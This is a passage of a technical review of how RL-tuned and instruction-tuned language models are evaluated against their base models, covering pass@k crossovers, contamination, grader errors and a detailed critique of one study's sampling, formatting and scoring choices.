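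The Zebra result clearly required training on the right kind of problem. GURU contains Zebra puzzles, and the test used new puzzles of the same type. Five other models trained from the same Qwen bases, mostly on mathematics or science, scored at most 1.2% on them, even with partial credit, while the two GURU models scored 39.4% and 45.2%. But similarity to the tuning data can't explain why AIME came out differently, because GURU has far more mathematics than logic. The difference could come from the base model's greater familiarity with mathematics, or from an AIME answer being much easier to guess than a whole grid, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

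The researchers also tracked the 7B model's pass@k during training on AIME, on abstract grid puzzles and on a simulation task. For the first 160 steps, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. The two-stage account predicts this order, but the order was reversed on the Countdown puzzles, where coverage grew first and then shrank. The models and algorithms also differed, so the task may not be the cause.

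### Recalling facts

Most studies of RLVR use problems that need many steps of reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning* (May 2026), Yang, Zang and colleagues applied RLVR to factual questions that the model had to answer directly, with no chain of thought. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. A larger Qwen model judged the answers. In a check of 200 answers, it accepted none that human annotators rejected.

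On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, tuning raised single-answer accuracy from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen. The tuned models needed one or two attempts to match their starting checkpoints with 16 or 32. Their lead narrowed substantially as k approached 256, both here and on two other sets of factual questions, but Yang and colleagues report no crossover.

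They conclude that training made facts the model already held easier to retrieve and taught it few new ones. That is plausible, but guessing could also make the curves converge. If the answer to a question is a year in the past century, 256 random guesses have a 92% chance of including it. The models also wrote no reasoning, so nobody can check whether they reached their answers soundly.

The hardest questions were the most useful for training. Training only on questions that the starting checkpoint had missed in all 128 attempts produced 83% of the full gain on average, compared with 31% for questions it had answered correctly at least 65 times. A question with a 0.5% solve rate has about an even chance of being missed in all 128 attempts. With five attempts in each of the eight training passes, it also has an 18% chance of being solved at least once, even if its solve rate never rises.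 In the overtraining study, training on unsolved mathematics problems likewise led to higher coverage than training on easy ones.

Reinforcement learning did not help on SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions. Llama's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, Qwen's fell slightly and OLMo's rose slightly. This training therefore improves factual recall on questions the model can sometimes answer, but anyone who tested only on SimpleQA would have concluded that it doesn't.

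### Questions with no single right answer

Pass@k doesn't suit every kind of knowledge. If we ask a model whether a 16-year-old in the United States has ever used marijuana, it should give a probability that matches the real share of 16-year-olds who have. Under pass@k, a model that said yes once and no once would pass every such question.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (November 2025), using ten sources of US population statistics on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. They compared the probability that a model gave to each possible answer with the real figures. A score of 100 means the two are statistically indistinguishable, and a score of 0 means the model did no better than treating all answers as equally likely or, on yes-or-no questions, always giving the more common answer.

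The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models used 94 tasks about groups defined by two to five traits, such as age and income. In all five model families, the instruction-tuned model matched or beat its base model overall. Instruction-tuned models did worse on some individual tasks, including several for the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

This is a little surprising, because post-training often concentrates probability on one answer, which should lower the score when an answer's true share is 30%. But the evidence is weak. The best open model averaged only 17 out of 100 on these tasks when the researchers read its answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, and Plečko and colleagues describe the overall effect of instruction tuning as insubstantial. Some of the difference may also be due to format, since a base model that hasn't been trained to answer with a letter may give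 every letter a similar probability and score close to zero, whatever it has learned.

### Problems the base model has already seen

A base model may do well on a benchmark because its pretraining data contained the problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and checking how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

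| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen could not have guessed the second half of so many problems, so its pretraining data must have included much of MATH-500. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. These correct answers are weaker evidence that it had memorized the answers, since a model that can recall the rest of a question can then solve it normally.

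Contamination can make a base model's coverage look like mathematical ability when part of it is memory. It doesn't automatically favour the base model over its tuned version, because both share the same pretraining. Many of the crossover results come from Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Contamination is unlikely to explain all of them, because Yue and colleagues also found crossovers with Llama 3.1 and on Minerva.

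Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers so that no model could have seen the problems before. Most answers are long decimals, so the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation, and separately on 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 others of the same length. Correct rewards raised its score steadily, random rewards did not reliably raise it, and rewarding wrong answers made it collapse.

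On a new task with answers that are almost impossible to guess, reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised the model's average score above its starting checkpoint's best of 16 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not pass the same mark, and neither test used the hundreds of attempts at which many crossovers appear.

### How well the base model already handles the task

The researchers who ran the arithmetic experiment blamed contamination for the gains that random rewards had produced on MATH-500. Wu, Wang and colleagues disagree in *Mirage or Method?* (2025; ICLR 2026). They argue that several surprising results, including those from training with random rewards or on a single example, depend on whether the model can already do the task, which they measure by its pass@k before training.

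Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained on mathematics and on logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent. SynLogic is a collection of generated puzzles, and Operation tests whether a model can apply newly defined mathematical operations.

| Model and task | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | One training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
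| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards helped in every row. Random rewards and single examples helped both models on Operation, where neither model could complete any truncated problem word for word, so memorization of the test is an unlikely explanation. Llama's gains there also show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, although Llama did not gain from them on MATH-500.

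Training that penalizes wrong answers without rewarding right ones followed the same pattern. It took Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500, almost as high as ordinary training did, but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic. This limits the scope of the earlier finding, from Qwen models on mathematics, that such training can raise pass@k at every k.

The account doesn't fit every result. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, although the researchers class that task as unfamiliar to the model. On MATH-500, a reward for correct formatting alone added 14.5 points, nearly as much as random rewards did, so much of the gain from random rewards may have come from better formatting. On Operation, however, the formatting reward added only 10.0 points, while random rewards added 26.4. The researchers also used the pass@k curves to classify tasks as familiar or unfamiliar, and setting a numerical threshold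 in advance would make the claim easier to test.

Contamination and familiarity could both contribute, since a model is usually good at the kinds of problem most common in its training data. Either way, a new training method tested only on Qwen and mathematics may fail on a task the base model can't already do. Publishing the base model's pass@k for each domain would show readers whether it could already solve such problems before the new training.

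### A test set from the same source

Researchers usually guard against memorization by training on one part of a benchmark and testing on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much this separation proves. For each of four benchmarks, they used GRPO to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the training set and another on the test set. The table gives pass@1 on the test set, in percent, averaged over ten runs for the trained models.

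| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on the training set | Trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Practising on the exam itself gave almost no advantage. Supervised fine-tuning was very different: on MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test set and 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training set. (The HeadQA starting score may be an error, because the paper lists the same figure as the result of fine-tuning on the test set.)

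The researchers conclude that the training and test sets of these benchmarks are too similar for a held-out test to reveal much about generalization. The small gap could also mean that reinforcement learning mostly changes general habits, which any similar problems would teach equally well. Training on a tenth of the MATH training set already gave 73.6%, which fits this explanation. Either way, a gain on the matching test set shows that training worked on problems similar to the training data, but not how it affected performance on less similar ones.

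### Averages that hide opposite results

Testing in several domains helps only if readers can see the separate results. If tuning lowers a model's pass@64 on contest mathematics by 10 points and raises it on logic puzzles by 10, the average of the two scores stays the same.

| | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Logic puzzles | 30% | 40% | +10 |
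| Average of the two domains | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| All problems pooled, 300 mathematics and 100 logic | 67.5% | 62.5% | −5 |
| All problems pooled, 100 mathematics and 300 logic | 42.5% | 47.5% | +5 |

The models' abilities are the same in every row, but the pooled score can make tuning look harmful or helpful depending on how many problems of each kind the benchmark contains.

The GURU study gives a real example by comparing Qwen2.5-7B trained on unfiltered mathematics data with the same model trained on mostly harder problems. The harder data raised the AIME 2024 score by 5.9 points but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, by 9.2. Across all seven benchmarks, the harder data led to an average score 0.8 points higher. Averaging within mathematics, code and tables first gives differences of +5.0, −4.8 and +0.3 points, and an overall difference close to zero. Neither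 average shows that someone who wants a mathematics model should choose the harder data and someone who wants a coding model should choose the unfiltered data.

A single task can also account for much of a model's average lead. GURU-32B beat Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B by an average of 6.7 points across 17 benchmarks, and Zebra puzzles, which were in its training data, contributed 2.6 of those points. It trailed by 12.6 points on AIME 2024.

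Averages can also hide differences within one domain. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on MATH problems of a single difficulty level, and the models' average scores were nearly identical. But the models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on both.

### Choosing and combining domains

A small set of tests can cover the main ways in which a domain decides the result:

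- one near the tuning data, such as new problems from the same contest, to check that the training worked
- one far from it, such as logic puzzles or clinical calculation for a model tuned on mathematics, to look for side effects
- one with answers that a model can't guess, such as programs with thorough hidden tests, so that success at large k is good evidence of ability
- one newer than the model, made of problems that people published or a program generated after the developers collected their data.

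One benchmark can serve more than one of these purposes. Problems from recent programming contests and the random arithmetic expressions are new, and their answers are hard to guess. AIME 2025 is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, but lucky guesses can still inflate its scores at large k. When a tuned model is compared with its base model, the problems should be newer than both models' training data, because the tuning data may be more recent than the pretraining data.

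Evaluators should choose the domains before they see the results. If tuning changed nothing and each of four domains had a 5% chance of showing a false reversal, the chance of finding at least one would be 19%. Evaluators should also check how much the base model already solves at large k, because that limits the gain a domain can show.

Each domain needs its own pass@k curve. If a single score is necessary, averaging within each domain before averaging across domains keeps the largest benchmark from dominating. Equal weighting is still a choice, and a company building a coding assistant has good reason to give code more weight. A paper should therefore report the weights with the score, along with the result for the worst domain. Its claims can then be as narrow as the evidence, for example that tuning improved pass@1 on contest mathematics and left pass@64 on logic puzzles unchanged.

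## A study of base and instruction-tuned models on math and clinical calculation

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues at the health company M42 in Abu Dhabi compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on mathematics and clinical calculation. The base models usually solved more problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. The researchers recommended that developers report base-model results and test in more than one domain. The advice is sound, but the test conditions favoured the base models, and some of the published scores appear to be wrong.

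### Design and main results

The 16 models range from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All the tuned ones are labeled "instruction-tuned", though their developers tuned them in different ways (Qwen3-8B, for instance, is distilled). Every model got 20 attempts at each problem, and the score is pass@20.

The table shows results on the 1,319 school word problems in GSM8K. A positive lead means that the base model scored higher.

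| Pair | Tuned model, no examples | Base model's lead | Tuned model, eight examples | Base model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8% | +1.7 | 85.8% | −2.6 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0% | +14.5 | 90.1% | +3.2 |
| Llama3-3B | 61.9% | −5.2 | 81.3% | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | +29.7 | 96.1% | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0% | +30.7 | 97.4% | −1.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.2% | +32.7 | 91.5% | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.9% | +26.7 | 95.8% | +1.3 |
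| Kimi-K2 | 67.6% | +31.2 | 95.8% | +2.1 |

Without examples in the prompt, seven of the eight base models outscored their instruction-tuned counterparts, five of them by more than 25 points. With eight examples, base models led in only four of the eight pairs, and never by more than 4 points.

The clinical test was MedCalc-Bench (MedCalc), a set of 1,047 questions (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Each gives a patient note and asks for the result of one of 55 medical calculators, such as an estimate of kidney function or a risk score. Six of the eight base models outscored their instruction-tuned counterparts without examples in the prompt, and seven did with one worked example.

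On MATH-500, the tuned model led in six of the eight pairs under the standard checker. The last benchmark, Math-Perturb Hard, contains 279 competition problems altered so that the familiar method no longer works. Tuned models scored much lower on it than on MATH-500; DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, fell from 95.2% to 77.8%. Munjal and colleagues took this as a sign that gains from tuning are brittle, but they published no base-model scores on the altered problems. The base models may have fallen just as far, and the altered problems may simply be harder.

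### Branching on the first token

The base and instruction-tuned models produced their 20 answers by different methods. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used a technique from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024). It starts one answer with each of the 20 most likely first tokens, and the model then always picks its most likely next token. The 20 answers therefore all start with different tokens, even if some of those tokens are improbable.

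Wang and Zhou designed the technique because a base model often answers immediately and gets it wrong when a short calculation would have produced the right answer. In one of their examples, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. Google's PaLM-2 began with the wrong answer, $60. Its tenth most likely opening led to a sentence about how to calculate the price, followed by the working and the correct answer, $64.

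Ordinary sampling rarely produces such openings. A first token with a probability of 0.1% has only a 2% chance of appearing in 20 samples, but branching always includes it if it ranks among the top 20. On GSM8K, the base model Mistral-7B scored 9.9% when it always took the most likely token. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples raised this to 12.9%, while branching into ten answers and choosing the most confident one raised it to 25.1%.

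Branching also helped tuned models, raising the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 31.2% to 38.2% on the same problems. Using it only for base models therefore gives them an advantage.

That advantage may be smaller when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. With such a prompt, the Mistral base model scored 39.4% by majority vote over ordinary samples and 40.2% by choosing the most confident branch, but 48.4% by combining the branches by confidence. So the base models in the M42 study might have done nearly as well with ordinary sampling at a suitable temperature.

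Pass@k assumes independent attempts, but branching produces these 20 answers through a fixed search that gives the same results every time. The base models' scores are therefore the share of problems for which that search finds at least one correct answer, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^20 doesn't apply to them.

### Twenty answers that are nearly the same

Munjal and colleagues sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which leaves very little variation. Compared with a temperature of 1, this raises the odds between any two tokens to the twentieth power, so odds of 3 to 2 become about 3,300 to 1. The choice still varies much only when two tokens are nearly tied. For example, a 51% to 49% preference becomes about 69% to 31%. A long answer contains some near ties, so the 20 answers need not be identical, but most will follow the same approach.

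The effect on pass@20 can be very large. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each solve every problem half the time under ordinary sampling. With 20 varied attempts, the base model would score close to 100%. If the tuned model repeats one answer 20 times, it would stay near 50%. The base model would appear to lead by 50 points even though the two were equally good.

Scores from Khandekar and colleagues suggest that something like this happened on MedCalc. They gave Llama 3 70B one attempt at each question.

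| Prompt | One attempt (Khandekar and colleagues) | Twenty attempts, tuned model (Munjal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Reason first | 35.5% | 44.9% |
| One worked example | 39.5% | 42.5% |

Nineteen extra attempts appear to have added 1 to 9 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of the model or different prompts.

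The temperature may be left over from single-answer testing. *MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2024), a set of medical benchmarks from the same laboratory, lists a temperature of 0.05 for MedCalc, where it measures ordinary accuracy. A low temperature is reasonable for that, but it defeats the purpose of drawing 20 samples.

On GSM8K with eight examples, four of the tuned models scored between 95% and 98% while probably giving close to one distinct answer per problem. Their base models needed 20 different openings to reach 93% to 98%. This is a strong argument for the tuned models if someone wants one good answer.

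Munjal and colleagues report results only for k = 20, so their results can't show a crossover. A base model that leads at 20 attempts might also have led at one, or trailed badly. Results at more values of k would still be hard to interpret, because the two models were sampled differently, which would make the tuned model's curve almost flat.

### Free text for one model and JSON for the other

The base models answered in free text. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, then copied out the first final answer it found in each text, without seeing the question. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and their answer into separate fields of a JSON object. A repair program fixed faults in the JSON, such as missing brackets.

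The tuned models' GSM8K scores without examples are hard to explain by mathematical ability. Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 67.6%, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%. The five largest tuned models all scored between 58% and 70% without examples, but between 91% and 97% when the prompt contained eight. A model that can solve 96% of school word problems with eight examples could almost certainly do the arithmetic without them, so the examples probably helped it present the answer correctly.

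The format could have lowered scores in at least two ways. The program may have marked correct answers as wrong, for instance if a model wrote "18 dollars" where the program required "18". Or the models may have reasoned less well while writing JSON.

An earlier paper, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested models on GSM8K with and without a required format. Llama-3-8B scored 75.1% in ordinary text and 48.9% when it had to follow a JSON template, and about 23% of its JSON answers could not be parsed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell about as much, from 76.0% to 49.3%, but almost all its output was valid, so parsing errors can't explain the drop.

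Newer models seem to handle JSON better, at least on easy problems. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON changed the GSM8K scores of four commercial models by no more than 4 points. On the hardest competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers hit the token limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points, and a much higher token limit did not remove the loss.

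All the models in the M42 study are open-weight, and *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that requiring a specific output format hurt reasoning in every open-weight model it tested. Most of the loss disappeared when the model reasoned freely first and a second step formatted the result. The M42 study tested its base models in almost exactly this way, since they wrote free text and a separate model extracted the answer.

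Damaged reasoning could therefore explain part of the gap. But it would be odd for JSON to hurt Kimi-K2 on school arithmetic far more than it hurt a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so misread answers seem more likely to be the main cause. The models' saved outputs would show which explanation is right.

The extractor could also have wrongly lowered or raised scores, for example by copying an intermediate number or by finishing a sum that the base model had left incomplete. Munjal and colleagues report no check of the extractor's accuracy.

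### Two checkers on MATH-500

Munjal and colleagues scored the MATH-500 answers with a standard rule-based grader and with Math-Verify, which tries to recognize equivalent mathematical expressions. The table shows the base model's lead under each.

| Pair | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +10.8 | +0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | −7.2 | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −5.4 | −3.4 |
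| Kimi-K2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

For Qwen3-14B, switching to Math-Verify raised the tuned model's score from 78.0% to 84.4% and lowered the base model's from 88.8% to 85.2%. For Kimi-K2, the sign of the difference changed, but 0.4 points on this benchmark is two problems, so neither result would justify calling one model better than the other.

Neither program is reliable enough to judge the other. When Munjal and colleagues read some of the answers, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct answer of 1/4 because the model used a different typesetting command from the answer key. Both programs rejected the answer "C" where the key had the same letter in brackets.

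Such false rejections are common. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers, including one from Hugging Face, on answers from a distilled reasoning model. On one set of mathematics problems, the checkers accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected 5% to 8% of correct ones. On the set they found hardest, they rejected 12% to 22% of correct answers.

These errors do more harm to a model that repeats itself. Suppose a checker rejects 8% of correct answers because of how the model wrote them. A model that writes a correct answer in 20 different ways will almost certainly have at least one accepted, while a model that writes it the same way every time will fail the problem 8% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that errors do cluster within problems, with a correlation of 0.53 among eight attempts at the same problem, though differences in difficulty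 may explain some of that. The tuned models' low temperature could therefore have lowered their MATH-500 scores even when their mathematics was right.

The choice of grader mattered even more on Math-Perturb Hard. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% under the standard grader and 68.1% under Math-Verify. Compared with MATH-500, its score dropped 38 points under the standard grader but 16 under Math-Verify, so more than half of the apparent loss of robustness depends on the grader.

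### Repeated rows in the MedCalc tables

The study lists a score for each of MedCalc's seven question categories. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of them and differ by two questions out of 240 in the seventh. The two models come from different companies, and their other results have little in common. On GSM8K without examples, one scored 86.5% and the other 56.7%.

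The scores are also suspiciously high. Both models scored about 62% without an example, 10 points above the Llama3-70B base model. They were the only base models that did worse with a worked example, falling to about 45% and 46%. Their leads over the tuned versions, 22.6 and 33.1 points, are the largest in that part of the study. A copying error or a mix-up of output files seems much more likely than a coincidence, so these two rows aren't reliable enough to use until someone reruns the tests.

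The table also gives identical scores in all seven categories for the Qwen3-0.6B base model with one example and the Qwen3-8B base model without examples. At least one of these rows is almost certainly wrong, and the error could favour either the base or the tuned models. The 0.6B row belongs to the only pair in which the tuned model led with one example, and the 8B row belongs to one of the two pairs in which the tuned model led without examples.

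All eight base models also score exactly the same in the "direct" setting, which asks for an immediate answer, as in the setting that asks for reasoning first. Branching always gives the same answers to the same prompt, so Munjal and colleagues may have run the base models once and listed the results twice. If so, the direct setting compares tuned models told not to reason with base models that were free to reason. Kimi-K2's gap of 38.2 points in that setting would then come mostly from the difference in instructions. The matching scores also can't support the study's suggestion that base models need less prompting than tuned ones.

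A smaller discrepancy is that DeepSeek-V3.1's base model scored 56.89% on a category with 240 questions, where 136 correct answers would give 56.67% and 137 would give 57.08%. Some answers may be missing.

Munjal and colleagues also overstate one result. They write that base models improve on both GSM8K and MedCalc when given examples, but four of the eight did worse on GSM8K.

### Scores a model can guess

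Of the 1,047 MedCalc questions, 380 use rule-based calculators that add up points. The correct answer is a whole number, often a small one, and the model's answer must match it exactly. One of these calculators checks eight criteria for a blood clot in the lung, so its score can only be between 0 and 8. Guessing at random among those nine scores would give the right answer at least once in 20 tries about 91% of the time.

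Branching makes guessing even easier. If a base model tends to begin with its answer, its 20 most likely first tokens may include nearly every digit. The tuned model would mostly repeat one number.

The results fit this explanation. The smallest base model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 93.3% of the diagnosis questions but only 5% of those that ask for a date or a length of time. When Khandekar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single attempt at the diagnosis questions without examples, it solved 28.3%. Base models led in the diagnosis and risk categories in all eight pairs when the M42 study gave them no examples.

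The remaining 667 questions use equations. Most have decimal answers, which a model must match to within 5%. Scoring each pair on these questions alone gives different results. The table leaves out the two pairs with nearly identical base scores.

| Pair, no examples | Base model's lead, all questions | Base model's lead, equations only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +12.3 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.8 | −16.3 |
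| Qwen3-14B | +9.9 | +6.9 |
| Llama3-70B | +6.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | +6.1 | +0.3 |

Kimi-K2's base model solved 64 more questions than its tuned version, and 62 of those came from the rule-based calculators. Only Qwen3-14B's base model still leads by more than 4 points, possibly because its answers are more varied.

MedCalc is also a weaker test of clinical reasoning than its name suggests. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. One misspelled variable left out the points for liver disease, so the answer key was wrong for every patient who had it. Adding the calculator's formula to the prompt raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Much of the benchmark's difficulty is therefore in remembering formulas. A model probably learned these in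 pretraining, so there is no obvious reason to expect a tuned model to remember them better than its base model.

### Which conclusions hold up

Munjal and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They warn that their results depend on the checker, the prompts and the decoding settings, and that they tested only a few benchmarks. They also say they can't tell which part of instruction tuning caused any difference. They leave "applying identical sampling methods to instruction-tuned models" to future work, explaining that they wanted to test a common assumption by giving base models a stronger sampling strategy. That question is legitimate but narrower than the one in the paper's title. They don't mention the difference in sampling in the abstract, and they call the study a controlled comparison in the introduction.

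Munjal and colleagues posted the paper on 19 January 2026. There is no sign of a later version that corrects the tables, or of publication at a conference or in a journal.

The checker result is the most secure. Two programs scored the same MATH-500 benchmark and gave gaps that differed by up to 12 points, so a paper that uses only one of them may report a difference that the other would not find. The study also gives good evidence that base models can solve a large share of school word problems with 20 varied openings and a lenient way of reading the answers. It is also a useful warning that a tuned model's score can rise by 30 points when the prompt includes examples.

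The results don't establish that instruction tuning weakens reasoning. The main evidence for that claim is the GSM8K gap without examples, which may be mostly due to format. The results also don't establish that the benefits of instruction tuning disappear in a clinical setting, because the evidence includes doubtful rows and many guessable answers.

The easiest way to test the GSM8K result would be to rescore the tuned models' saved answers with the extractor used for the base models, which requires no new model runs. If their scores rose from around 67% to above 90%, the answer format would explain most of the gap.

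The rest needs new samples, though the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 pairs would be enough to start. Both models in each pair should answer in free text and in JSON, using both branching and ordinary sampling at several temperatures. With 200 ordinary samples per problem, the researchers could plot pass@k for k from 1 to 100. They would also need base-model scores on Math-Perturb Hard and new runs for the doubtful MedCalc rows, with a corrected answer key and separate results for the equation-based questions. A base model that trailed its instruction-tuned counterpart at one attempt but led at 20 under the same conditions would show a real crossover.
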